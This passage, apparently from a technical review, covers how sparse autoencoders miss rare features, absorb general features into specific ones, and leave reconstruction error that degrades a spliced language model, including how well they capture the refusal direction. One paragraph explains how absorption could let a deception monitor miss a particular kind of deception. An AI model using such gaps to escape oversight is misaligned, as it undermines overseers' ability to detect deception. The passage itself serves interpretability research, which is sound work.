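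Under the same model, an SAE could get a good reconstruction score with a very incomplete dictionary. Suppose the language model has a billion features of equal strength. The 12 million most common are 1.2% of them but account for about 79% of the total $f \times s$. An SAE could therefore miss nearly 99% of the features and still reconstruct most of its input.

Extrapolating the pattern, Templeton and colleagues estimate that an SAE would need on the order of a billion live latents to capture a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens. That is about 80 times as many as their largest SAE has, so the estimate goes far beyond the data. If a feature must appear in the training text some fixed number of times before an SAE can learn it, the amount of text must also grow in proportion to the number of latents.

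The threshold is approximate because the measurements behind it are rough. The search counted names, so it included "lead" the verb along with lead the metal and missed passages that describe a thing without naming it. The researchers also counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a 10-million-token sample, but a latent that fires on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of not firing in a sample that size. The largest SAE may therefore have more live latents than the researchers thought.

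More importantly, the SAEs were trained on text very similar to Claude's own training data. If "marmoset" has no latent, the SAE's training text may have mentioned marmosets too rarely, or Claude may represent them only weakly. Training SAEs on chosen domains helps to separate these explanations. The study also didn't measure strength or usefulness, so it supports the part of the argument about $f$ but doesn't test the part about $s$.

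### Common tokens take up much of the dictionary

If latents compete for places in the dictionary, common patterns should occupy a large share of it and rare ones should have larger errors. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, found both in RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. When they gave the model single tokens with no other context, the SAEs had lower squared error on tokens that were more frequent in web text, at all three layers they plotted.

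Some short sequences occur in the training text more than a million times as often as an arbitrary sequence of the same length, and every occurrence counts towards the average loss that the SAE minimises. Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common two-token sequences. These shares overlap because one latent can do both. In their account, the most common tokens have their own latents, while less common tokens share a latent with others of similar meaning.

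The fall in error with frequency was weaker for two-token sequences. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest this is because even a rare pair usually consists of common tokens, whose latents can provide much of the reconstruction. If so, a rare behaviour that combines familiar parts in an unusual way, such as the forgery request, may be reconstructed with less error than one that contains an unusual part.

Raw squared error also depends on how large the activations are, and rare tokens might have larger ones, so a correlation between frequency and error doesn't prove that common tokens crowd out the rest. Dooms and Wilhelm also provide better evidence by adding a table to the SAE, with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. The SAE adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction, so its latents only have to account for what the context contributes.

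With the table, SAEs needed about 25% fewer active latents to reach the same error, and fewer than 5% of the latents responded to any single token. The researchers also scored 20 latents from each SAE by hand for complexity, from 1 (detects a single token) to 5 (has a deep meaning). The average for TopK SAEs rose from 1.7 to 3.0. They warn that 20 latents is a small sample, but the change is in the direction expected if common tokens had been taking places that subtler features could use.

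The table also improved the spliced model's predictions. In Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model, splicing an ordinary TopK SAE into layer 12 raised the cross-entropy by 7.6%, and the version with a table raised it by 4.5%. Those SAEs trained on only 70 million tokens, so longer training might change the gap. The improvement is an average, so we can't tell from it whether rare abilities gained more than common ones.

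### A theory of which features come first

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a version of the claim that dictionaries fill up from the most common features. They suppose that a language model builds each representation from a fixed stock of $M$ "atomic" features, using at most $K$ of them at once. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms ranked from most to least common, and let

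$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M$$

be the combined frequency of all the atoms after the $m$th. Then an SAE with $m$ latents will have one that closely matches atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the guarantee extends to rarer and rarer atoms.

The theorem ranks atoms by frequency $f$ alone, rather than by the product $f \times s$, because it assumes that their strengths $s$ are broadly similar. It therefore does not cover a feature that is rare but very strong. It also assumes that no atom always appears with another, that the SAE allows the right number of active latents, and that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible error.

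The guarantee is weak, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. If the frequency of the $i$th atom falls as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ greater than 1, the theorem covers a number of atoms proportional to $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$ and 10,000 latents, that is on the order of 100 atoms. At $\alpha = 1$ (Zipf's law), the rare atoms together are so common that the theorem guarantees almost nothing unless the dictionary has nearly as many latents as there are atoms. The theorem therefore can't explain the threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet. In simulations, though, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees.

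Peng and colleagues tested the theory by training SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on the outputs of two embedding models from Google and Nvidia. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly for search. If SAEs learn the most prevalent atoms first, the features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. About 70% of the latents in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in all five larger SAEs, and latents for more prevalent features were more likely to reappear. The larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad features and added a longer tail of specific ones.

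These results fit the idea that dictionaries add common features before rare ones as they grow. But an embedding summarises a text, whereas an activation in the residual stream also contains what the model needs to predict the next token. The researchers suggest residual streams as a natural next test. They also didn't know the true atoms of either embedding model, so a latent that persists across sizes might be an atom, or a mixture that is useful to SAEs of many sizes.

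### When training misses features it has room for

In the arguments above, a rare feature lacks a latent because using that latent for another feature would reduce the error more. Training may also fail to find a feature even when there are spare latents. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that a latent that almost never fires receives almost no training signal and can go dead. They also argue that if all latents had to fire equally often, the SAE might suppress a rare feature such as "marmoset" or handle a common one such as "cat" badly.

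In a revised conference version, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data. They made each vector by adding three features from a known list, so they could count exactly how many features an SAE found. All the features in a dataset were equally common, which ruled out competition between common and rare ones. They then forced the latents to fire at a rate $p$, which they varied.

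The SAEs found the features only when $p$ lay in a band starting near the features' own frequency $f$. According to the accompanying theory, the band is

$$f \lesssim p \lesssim \min\{\sqrt{f},\; d f\}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and the symbol $\lesssim$ ignores logarithmic factors. For a feature active on one input in a million, in a space of 1,000 dimensions, a latent should fire on somewhere between one input in a million and one in a thousand. A latent that fires on 10% of inputs is much too indiscriminate to learn it.

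Group Bias Adaptation is a training method that sets the latents' firing rates directly. It divides the latents into groups, ten by default, with target rates from 10% of inputs down to 0.01%. At regular intervals it checks how often each latent has fired. If a latent fires more often than its group's target, the method lowers that latent's encoder bias, which makes it harder to activate. If a latent hardly ever fires, the method raises its bias.

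Lamsiyah and colleagues report a synthetic test of frequency coverage from the same paper. The data contained 128 known features, and a feature counted as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it. When the target rates covered the whole range of feature frequencies, the method found all 128. With a badly chosen range, it found five (3.9%). TopK SAEs were also sensitive to their settings, finding 98.4% of the features with 20 active latents per input and 23.4% with 50.

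An SAE can miss a feature even if it isn't unusually rare. The TopK runs lost about 96 more features when the researchers allowed more latents to fire. A missing latent is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is rare, though an SAE whose latents all fire too often will still be especially bad for rare features.

Group Bias Adaptation was built to help with features that are rare by ordinary standards, but it also has a lower limit on how rare they can be. In their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues raised the bias of any latent that fired on fewer than one input in a million. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, the threshold for a feature to have a latent was about one mention in 12 million tokens. The method would push a latent for a feature that rare to fire more often than it should.

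On models from Alibaba and Google with 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues kept 99% of latents alive and achieved about the same balance of error and sparsity as TopK. Covering a wider range of frequencies therefore seems to add little to the average error. Nobody has a list of these models' true features, so recovery rates can't be measured directly on them as they were on artificial data.

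In a theoretical analysis, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that standard SAEs shrink the true features or lose them altogether unless the features are extremely sparse, meaning that very few are active on any input. This is likely because sparse features seldom occur together, so the SAE gets separate examples of each. That requires nearly all features to be rare, so the result is compatible with a rare feature being harder to recover when others are common. A marmoset feature that appears among dozens of common features is still at a disadvantage, because the SAE gets few examples of it and none in which it appears alone.

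### What happens to a feature without a latent

An SAE may still reconstruct a feature that has no latent of its own by combining several general latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City. If an SAE had one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state, the two would be enough to identify the city.

By combining 50 latents for counties with 20 for kinds of place, an SAE could distinguish 1,000 pairings using only 70 latents. It might represent Ashby-de-la-Zouch as a market town in Leicestershire, and the spliced model could then answer a question about its county. But Melton Mowbray, which is famous for its pork pies, is also a market town in Leicestershire. Unless other latents separate the two, the spliced model might attribute the pies to Ashby.

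The outcome therefore depends on which part of the feature is missing and whether later layers need it. Write the rare feature's direction as

$$u = u_{\text{shared}} + u_{\text{own}}$$

where $u_{\text{shared}}$ is the part that the active latents can rebuild and $u_{\text{own}}$ is what remains. Splicing removes only $u_{\text{own}}$. If the model uses the shared part to name the county, this ability survives. If it uses the remainder to distinguish Ashby from Melton Mowbray, the model loses the distinction, even if $u_{\text{own}}$ is so short that it hardly affects the reconstruction error.

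Small SAEs also merge features. In an SAE of size 4,096, Peng and colleagues found a latent that responded to the word "transform", mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy franchise. The SAE of size 131,072 had separate latents for these. The smaller SAE's merged latent still fires on a question about which Transformers robots are stronger, but its direction is a mixture, so other latents would have to supply the information that the question isn't about electricity.

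The intact Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. About 13 boroughs had no latent that the search could find. If each borough needs its own latent, the model with the SAE spliced in should fail to list roughly those 13. If general latents can rebuild them, it might still list them all. The study reports which boroughs have latents, but this is not enough to tell whether a missing latent means a missing ability.

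The frequency argument is also about features, and a rare behaviour need not depend on a rare feature. A model might refuse the forgery request because it combines features for signatures, dishonesty and legal documents, all of which are fairly common. An SAE with latents for all three could preserve the refusal even though the request almost never occurs. The argument predicts a loss only if the refusal depends on a rare feature, such as one specific to forgery, that the common latents can't reconstruct.

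### Splitting and absorption

The extra latents in a larger SAE can go to concepts that a smaller SAE already represents. In feature splitting, a concept with one latent in the small SAE has several more specific latents in the larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two related latents in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger SAEs also had latents for new concepts, including a group for earthquakes that had no counterpart among the nearest latents in the smallest SAE.

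An SAE can reduce its error more by splitting the latent for a common topic than by adding a first latent for a rare feature. Suppose a topic is active on one token in a thousand, and splitting its latent in two would reduce the squared error by 0.01 on each of those tokens. The average reduction over all tokens is 0.00001. A first latent for a feature of squared strength 1 that occurs on one token in a million reduces the average error by at most 0.000001, a tenth as much. An SAE could therefore have more latents than the model has common features and still lack latents for rare ones.

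In absorption, a related effect, a specific latent fires in place of a general one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with the word "short" in *A is for Absorption*. An SAE could represent the word with one latent for "short" and another for "starts with S". But every instance of "short" starts with S, so the SAE can build the S direction into the latent for "short" and leave the general latent off. This gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent.

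Suppose that the two features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. The L1 penalty is $2\lambda$ if each feature has its own latent, and $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$, if a single latent points along their sum. The reconstruction is exact in both cases, so training favours the single latent.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. They then made one feature occur only when a more common feature was present. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature appeared, and the rarer feature's latent pointed in a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected.

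The researchers found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B. One latent fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. The "short" latent's direction contained only about a fifth as much of the S direction as the general latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent lowered the model's score for naming the correct first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. The researchers found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested.

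Peng and colleagues suggest that absorption may disappear in sufficiently large SAEs. In their smallest SAE for the Google embedding model, one latent responded to 96% of inputs with the prefix "ab" and to most inputs with other prefixes starting with "a". In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the best general latent for "a" responded to only 24% of the "ab" inputs, because a more specific latent responded to them instead. With 131,072 latents, the general latent responded to 95%. This dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest.

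Chanin and colleagues are less optimistic and doubt that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is enough. They worked with residual streams and the other group with embeddings, so both results may be right. The disagreement matters less for the question of lost abilities, because in both accounts the information moves to another latent and remains in the reconstruction. If a latent for a general property doesn't fire, that is therefore poor evidence that splicing in the SAE removes the property.

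Absorption is a more serious problem for a researcher who reads the latents. If she uses a general deception latent to detect deception, it might fail to fire on one particular kind because a more specific latent has absorbed it. The SAE would then have a latent for the rare kind, which is almost the opposite of leaving the rare feature out, but a researcher who monitors only the general latent would miss that kind either way.

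The first-letter experiments can't show whether splicing damages the model's spelling, because Chanin and colleagues added the reconstruction error back to keep the model's output unchanged. The latent for "short" supplies about as much of the S direction as the general "starts with S" latent it replaces, so spelling might well survive a splice without the error added back. If a word starting with S is too rare to have its own latent, the general latent can still supply its first letter, but the information that distinguishes it from other S words is more likely to end up in the error.

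## Why would everyday predictions suffer too?

Splicing an SAE into a model replaces the activation on every token, including common ones like full stops and the "the" in "of the", with a reconstruction that is slightly wrong on nearly all of them. An SAE could have a latent for every common feature and still make these errors. If later layers are sensitive to them, everyday predictions should get worse along with specialised ones.

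### Reconstructions compared with random noise

In March 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested whether the size of an SAE's error accounts for the damage it does. He used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, each with 32 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions. At one layer at a time, he replaced every activation $h$ with its reconstruction $\hat{h}$, over 16,000 passages of 128 tokens. He then repeated the run with a random point exactly as far from $h$ as the reconstruction was:

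$$h_{\text{random}} = h + \lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert\, r$$

where $r$ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. If only the size of the error mattered, both replacements would do the same damage. Instead, the reconstruction produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence, depending on the layer, and raised the loss about 2 to 4 times as much. With SAEs for the outputs of attention layers the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

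Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. SAEs tend to produce vectors that are too short, but correcting for length didn't close the gap. To test whether errors on neighbouring tokens reinforce each other in a way that independent noise doesn't, he replaced the activation of only one token in each passage. The reconstruction still caused more than twice as much KL divergence at that token as the noise did.

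The damage seems broad. The whole distribution of KL values was higher with the reconstruction than with the noise, so a few very bad predictions don't explain the higher average. Gurnee also found no correlation between a token's frequency and how much worse the reconstruction did than the noise. The 20 tokens with the largest average gap looked rare, but the ranking included any token with at least five occurrences. Averages over so few occurrences vary a lot, so rare tokens end up at both ends of the ranking.

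This is weaker evidence against the rare-first view than it seems. Gurnee matched the noise to the size of each error. If rare tokens have larger errors, as Dooms and Wilhelm found for single tokens, they also received more noise, so the comparison cancels out the difference in error size. The lack of correlation shows only that an error of a given size isn't especially harmful on rare tokens.

### Behaviour or noise?

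A commenter replying to Gurnee questioned whether a good reconstruction has to preserve every probability. If splicing in the reconstruction makes the correct next token less likely, it has probably damaged something that the model does for a reason. If it only moves probability between wrong tokens, the change may be noise that researchers should ignore. The commenter was unsure, because researchers may also want to explain cases where a model is confidently wrong. The objection doesn't fully account for Gurnee's results, because loss also rose, and shifts between wrong tokens don't affect loss.

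Another reply took the result as tentative evidence *for* SAEs. On this account, later layers read an activation along particular directions and ignore small values as interference. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so a random change puts on average only 1/768 of its squared length along any one direction, and later layers mostly ignore it. An error along the directions that the model uses would have a much larger effect, so large effects suggest that the SAE has found roughly the right directions. Gurnee thought the explanation must be more complicated. He compared individual reconstructions with 500 random points each, and found that many did about as well as the random points and many did very badly. The theory seemed to predict that all would do badly.

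Later that year, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that much of the gap came from the choice of noise. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and noise that ignores this falls mostly in directions where they hardly vary. They therefore moved each activation along the difference between two other real activations, and in a second version used artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They left the original activation out of both calculations because moving away from it partly erases it, which has a large effect of its own.

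Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's result when they used his type of noise. When they used their own, the average KL divergence was generally close to that of the SAE reconstruction. At layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs at several sparsity levels, but the match varied considerably between layers.

The correction makes the errors less mysterious, but the reconstructions still change the predictions just as much. It also suggests how the damage could be broad. The difference between two ordinary activations presumably consists mostly of common features, and changing an activation by that difference does about as much harm as an SAE error of the same length. This doesn't show that the SAE error also consists mostly of common features, since different changes can have the same average effect.

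### The error that more latents do not remove

If the error came only from features without latents, it should shrink towards zero as the dictionary grows. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by splitting the error into two parts:

$$h - \hat{h} = Bh + n$$

They fit the matrix $B$ by linear regression, so $Bh$ predicts as much of the error as any linear function of the activation can. They called $Bh$ the linear error and the remainder $n$ the nonlinear error.

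A missing feature should contribute mainly to the linear error. If a feature with direction $u$ has no latent and doesn't overlap with other features, the SAE misses $(u^\top h)\,u$, which is the matrix $uu^\top$ times $h$. Errors that depend on which latents fire are harder to express as one fixed matrix.

Engels and colleagues fitted $B$ on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others, using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The predicted error accounted for 15% to 72% of the variance in the actual error, depending on the SAE. Its cosine similarity with $h$ was only about 0.5, so the SAEs' tendency to produce vectors that are too short doesn't fully explain the result. An SAE that shrank every activation by 10%, for example, would have an error of exactly $0.1h$, which points in the same direction as $h$.

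The linear error shrank as the number of latents grew. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant when the number of active latents was held fixed. It fell somewhat at some other layers, but few SAEs were available there to establish the trend. A better method of choosing latent values for each activation reduced total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

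The nonlinear error also contributes to the performance lost when the autoencoder's reconstruction is spliced into the model. In experiments on Gemma 2 9B, researchers added back one part of the error at a time and measured how much performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. A larger dictionary could therefore keep adding latents for rare features and still leave some loss that none of them removes.

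Other tests suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are fairly small, so the nonlinear error may still contain some ordinary features.

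The largest errors also stay on much the same tokens as the dictionary grows. Multiplying the size of a small SAE's error on a token by a constant gave a good prediction of the size of a larger SAE's error on that token. If extra latents mainly reduced the error on tokens with particular rare features, we might expect the ranking of tokens by error to change more. But a token with many rare features could remain among the worst even after some of those features had gained latents.

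The token itself determines the size of the error only in the first few layers. At later layers of Gemma 2 9B, the identity of the current token was a much worse predictor of error size than the activation. Token frequency can't do much better than identity, because the token's identity determines its frequency. Context must therefore explain a good part of the error, but that context could be a rare topic or an ordinary sentence.

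The persistent nonlinear error is good evidence for damage beyond missing rare features, but it places no limit on how many very rare features are missing. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens would probably be absent from all 247,000 activations in the study. Even if it appeared once, a regression fitted to the average would be unlikely to predict its error.

The nonlinear error fell when more latents could fire on each token, so part of it probably comes from the limit on active latents. That limit applies to common tokens as well as rare ones, and a larger dictionary doesn't remove it.

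### Latents spent on a few huge activations

An SAE can also use its active latents inefficiently. In many language models, early feed-forward layers write very large values into a few coordinates of a few tokens, often the first token in the passage. Later attention heads use these tokens as "attention sinks", which receive attention that isn't needed elsewhere. These values create the dominant direction of variance, which Delisle and Tan call PC1 (first principal component).

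A single latent pointing along PC1 could reconstruct that part of the activation. TopK training doesn't require this solution. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction, $w$ a direction perpendicular to it, and

$$d_1 = v\cos\theta + w\sin\theta, \qquad d_2 = v\cos\theta - w\sin\theta$$

Adding equal amounts of $d_1$ and $d_2$ cancels the $w$ parts and leaves only $v$. Training a TopK SAE does not penalize large latent values, so the SAE can reconstruct PC1 from many such combinations, and different training runs find different ones. On tokens with extreme activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1, which left very little capacity for the rest of the activation.

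Ordinary tokens were mostly unaffected in two of these models, with an average of about 3 PC1-aligned latents in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, 27 of an ordinary token's 64 active latents were PC1-aligned, and ordinary tokens make up 98% of the text.

Delisle and Tan tested a repair they call a bypass. They subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back before the later layers run. The SAE can then use its latents for everything else. They measured the splice cost, in nats per prediction, with and without the bypass for nine models. They used one SAE of each kind per model and about 18,000 predictions from Wikipedia text.

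| Model | Standard SAE | SAE with bypass | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |

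The bypass version stores one extra number per token, the PC1 component, but this hardly matters for Qwen. When Delisle and Tan reduced the number of latents by one to compensate, the SAE kept 99.4% of its improvement in reconstructing the other directions.

Qwen's result is the best evidence here that an SAE can damage ordinary text for reasons unrelated to rare features. On ordinary tokens, the bypass reduced the squared error outside PC1 by 15% in Qwen, compared with 1.9% in GPT-2 and 0.8% in Pythia-1.4B. In the eight models other than Qwen, at least 89% of the damage from splicing in the SAE remained after the bypass, so massive activations can't be the main cause there.

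Even for Qwen, the improvement in loss might not be spread over everyday predictions. Delisle and Tan's test used 256 passages, and the bypass would produce the whole reduction in the table if it improved only the first prediction in each passage, by about 3.6 nats. This is an extreme case, but an experiment on GPT-2 gives some reason to consider it. The 50 latents whose removal most increased the loss were mostly ones that differed between training runs, as the PC1 combinations do. When the ranking excluded predictions made at the first token, the share of the top 50 that recurred in another run rose from 5.5% to 70%. Much of the increase in loss from removing a PC1 latent from GPT-2's SAE therefore seems to occur at the first token.

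### Features that interfere with each other

Interference between features could distort common ones too. Cui and colleagues' theory predicts distortion unless features are extremely sparse. They write the activation as $h = Ax$, where $x$ lists the strengths of the true features and $A$ holds their directions. There are more features than dimensions. The theory assumes that features occur independently, have the same distribution of strengths, and are each absent with the same probability $S$. The SAE has at least as many latents as features, uses the same weights to encode and decode, and has no bias or sparsity penalty. Overlapping features must also point away from each other in regular arrangements, such as opposite directions or the corners of a triangle.

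Under these assumptions, Cui and colleagues propose $A^\top$ as the best encoder, which gives latents

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(A^\top A x)$$

In their first example, the feature strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the second and third features point in opposite directions. The latents come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The two strongest features mostly cancel out, while the weakest, which overlaps with neither, keeps its full strength. The distortion disappears when $S$ is close to 1.

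A distorted latent doesn't always damage the prediction, though. In this example, the opposing features partly cancelled before reaching the SAE, leaving an activation of (0.5, 0.2). Decoding the latents also gives (0.5, 0.2), so the splice changes nothing. Neither the SAE nor the language model's later layers could have recovered the original strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 from that activation alone.

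The second example does involve a loss. Three features point to the corners of a triangle, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the latents are 0.3, 0 and 0. The original activation is about (0.17, 0.3), while the reconstruction is (0, 0.3). Splicing in the reconstruction would therefore remove a quarter of the activation's squared length.

However, the proposed encoder isn't always the best one for the triangle. When two features are equally active, the reconstruction is only half as long as it should be. A very small increase in all the weights lengthens it and does almost no harm when only one feature is active. So whenever such pairs occur, slightly larger weights give a lower average error, and the exact formula can't be right in general. The broader claim about interference has some experimental support. Cui and colleagues trained SAEs with 200 latents on artificial data with 200 features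 in 20 dimensions, and each latent responded to fewer features as the features became sparser.

They also trained a weighted SAE, which counts errors in some dimensions more heavily than in others. When features were not very sparse, it recovered their true strengths better than a standard SAE and reconstructed the activations about equally well. This is another sign that how well an SAE recovers features does not always track how much the model's loss rises when the SAE is spliced in.

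Every feature in the theory is equally rare, so it doesn't show whether rare or common features suffer more. An opposing pair suggests what would happen if frequencies differed. If the features are independent, each is distorted only when the other is present. If one is active on 30% of tokens and the other on one in a million, the rare feature is distorted on 30% of its appearances and the common feature on one in a million of its appearances. Two common features that oppose each other would both be distorted often. The theory therefore weakens the case for a simple rule that rare features are lost first, but it doesn't imply that common features are worse off.

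### Which predictions can an error overturn?

Even if the SAE's error affects every token, it may change the model's answer on only a few. Let $p_1$ be the probability of the model's preferred next token and $p_2$ that of its second choice. The margin between them is

$$m = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Splicing changes the most likely token only if it reduces this margin below zero or raises a third token above both. If the model gives "Zouch" a probability of 0.95 after "Ashby-de-la-" and the next most likely token 0.03, the margin is 3.5. An error that reduces the margin by 0.5 still leaves "Zouch" about 19 times as likely as the other token. But if the model gives "large" 0.41 and "big" 0.39, the margin is only 0.05, and the same error makes "big" the most likely word.

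The second change would count as a changed prediction but not as a lost ability. English often allows several good continuations, so a splice could change a fair number of common predictions without making the text noticeably worse. It would still raise the average loss if it made the probabilities less accurate.

There is also evidence that models tolerate some error with little change in their output. As Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's activations further from their original values, the KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose more steadily. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also reports such plateaus around the model's own activations, but none around artificial activations built from SAE latents to resemble them. A realistic combination of latents may therefore not be enough to reproduce this tolerance.

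The most direct example is end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the language model's output rather than the activation alone. They typically have large reconstruction errors but a low KL divergence. When Lee and Heimersheim moved layer 6 activations in the direction of these errors, the output changed little until the distance reached about 50, compared with an average of about 82 between two unrelated activations at that layer. An SAE can evidently make a large error on every token without doing much damage, provided the error lies in directions to which the model is insensitive.

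An evenly spread error could still damage some abilities much more than others. If splicing shifted every margin by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, a prediction with a margin of 0.5 would change about 16% of the time, but one with a margin of 2 only about once in 30,000 times. If a model is less certain when it uses a rare skill, it would lose that skill first, even though the error was spread evenly across tokens. A rare behaviour with a wide margin, such as a firm refusal to help forge a signature, could survive when many everyday word choices change.

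Small changes also matter more in tasks with many dependent steps. If a splice changes 1% of the steps in a calculation, and each change makes the answer wrong, a 50-step calculation will be right only about 60% of the time. An email with 1% of its words changed might still read well. The calculation could therefore fail more often than the email even if every number and operation in it were common.

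## Is the cause rarity, or a gap in the training data?

The argument from frequency depends on how often a feature appears in the SAE's training text, which can be very different from how often the feature matters to the model's users. Chat models regularly refuse users' requests, but web pages seldom contain a harmful request addressed to an assistant, so refusal is rare in the training text of an SAE trained on web pages.

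By the threshold Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE with 32,768 live latents should cover concepts that occur more than once in about 33,000 tokens. If, hypothetically, chats average 300 tokens and one in 50 contains a harmful request, such requests occur once in 15,000 tokens, and an SAE trained on chats should have a latent for them. If they occur only once per million tokens in web text, an SAE trained on web text should not.

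Rarity and a training gap work through the same mechanism, but they suggest different remedies. If an ability is rare in every kind of text, the SAE probably needs many more latents to capture it. If the SAE's training text happened to omit it, an SAE of the same size should capture it after training on different text, though it may lose something else.

### Two SAEs for one chat model

In 2024, researchers tested this on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. They trained one SAE on the Pile, a large dataset of mostly web text, and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million chatbot conversations. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained with identical settings on 400 million tokens of activations from the middle of the model. The researchers also formatted the Pile passages as user messages, so that the chat format alone wouldn't separate the two datasets.

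They then tested both SAEs on both kinds of text, using 20 passages of 2,048 tokens for each test.

| SAE's training text | Test text | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Web | Chats | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| Chats | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |

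Each SAE did better on the kind of text it had trained on. On chats, splicing in the web SAE did 29% more damage than splicing in the chat SAE. On web text, the chat SAE did 2.2 times as much damage as the web SAE. The chat SAE also did worse on web text than on chats, which we wouldn't expect if chats were simply harder to reconstruct. So the damage depended on the match between the training text and the test text, at least on average.

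To study refusal, the researchers used a result from Arditi and colleagues, who had found that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether a chat model refuses. It is the difference between two average activations, both taken at the last token before the model's reply:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

One average is over harmful requests and the other over harmless ones. Passing every activation through the SAE first gives a reconstructed direction $\hat{r}$. The decoder's constant cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

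$$\hat{r} = D\,(\bar{z}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{z}_{\text{harmless}})$$

This is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests that the later layers would receive from a spliced model. The chat SAE's version was much closer to the true direction in both cosine similarity and relative squared error, $\lVert r - \hat{r}\rVert^2 / \lVert r\rVert^2$.

The chat SAE also needed far fewer latents to match $r$. The researchers ranked each SAE's latents by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless requests, kept the top few, and refitted their weights to match $r$ as closely as possible. One latent from the chat SAE matched $r$ better than 32 from the web SAE. That latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The web SAE's top latent fired on formatting tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply, and its second fired on line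 breaks, often in text about chemistry.

The single latent in the web SAE that best matched the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers suggest that text about harm is common on the web while harmful instructions are rare, so the SAE learned a latent for the broader concept. Such a latent would probably not fire on a request to forge a signature on a will, because the request contains no alarming words.

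The amount of training text doesn't explain the difference. A third SAE, trained on only the users' instructions from the chats (about 100 million tokens), reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web SAE did after training on 400 million. The choice of model also mattered less than the choice of text. The researchers trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before it learned to follow instructions. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text.

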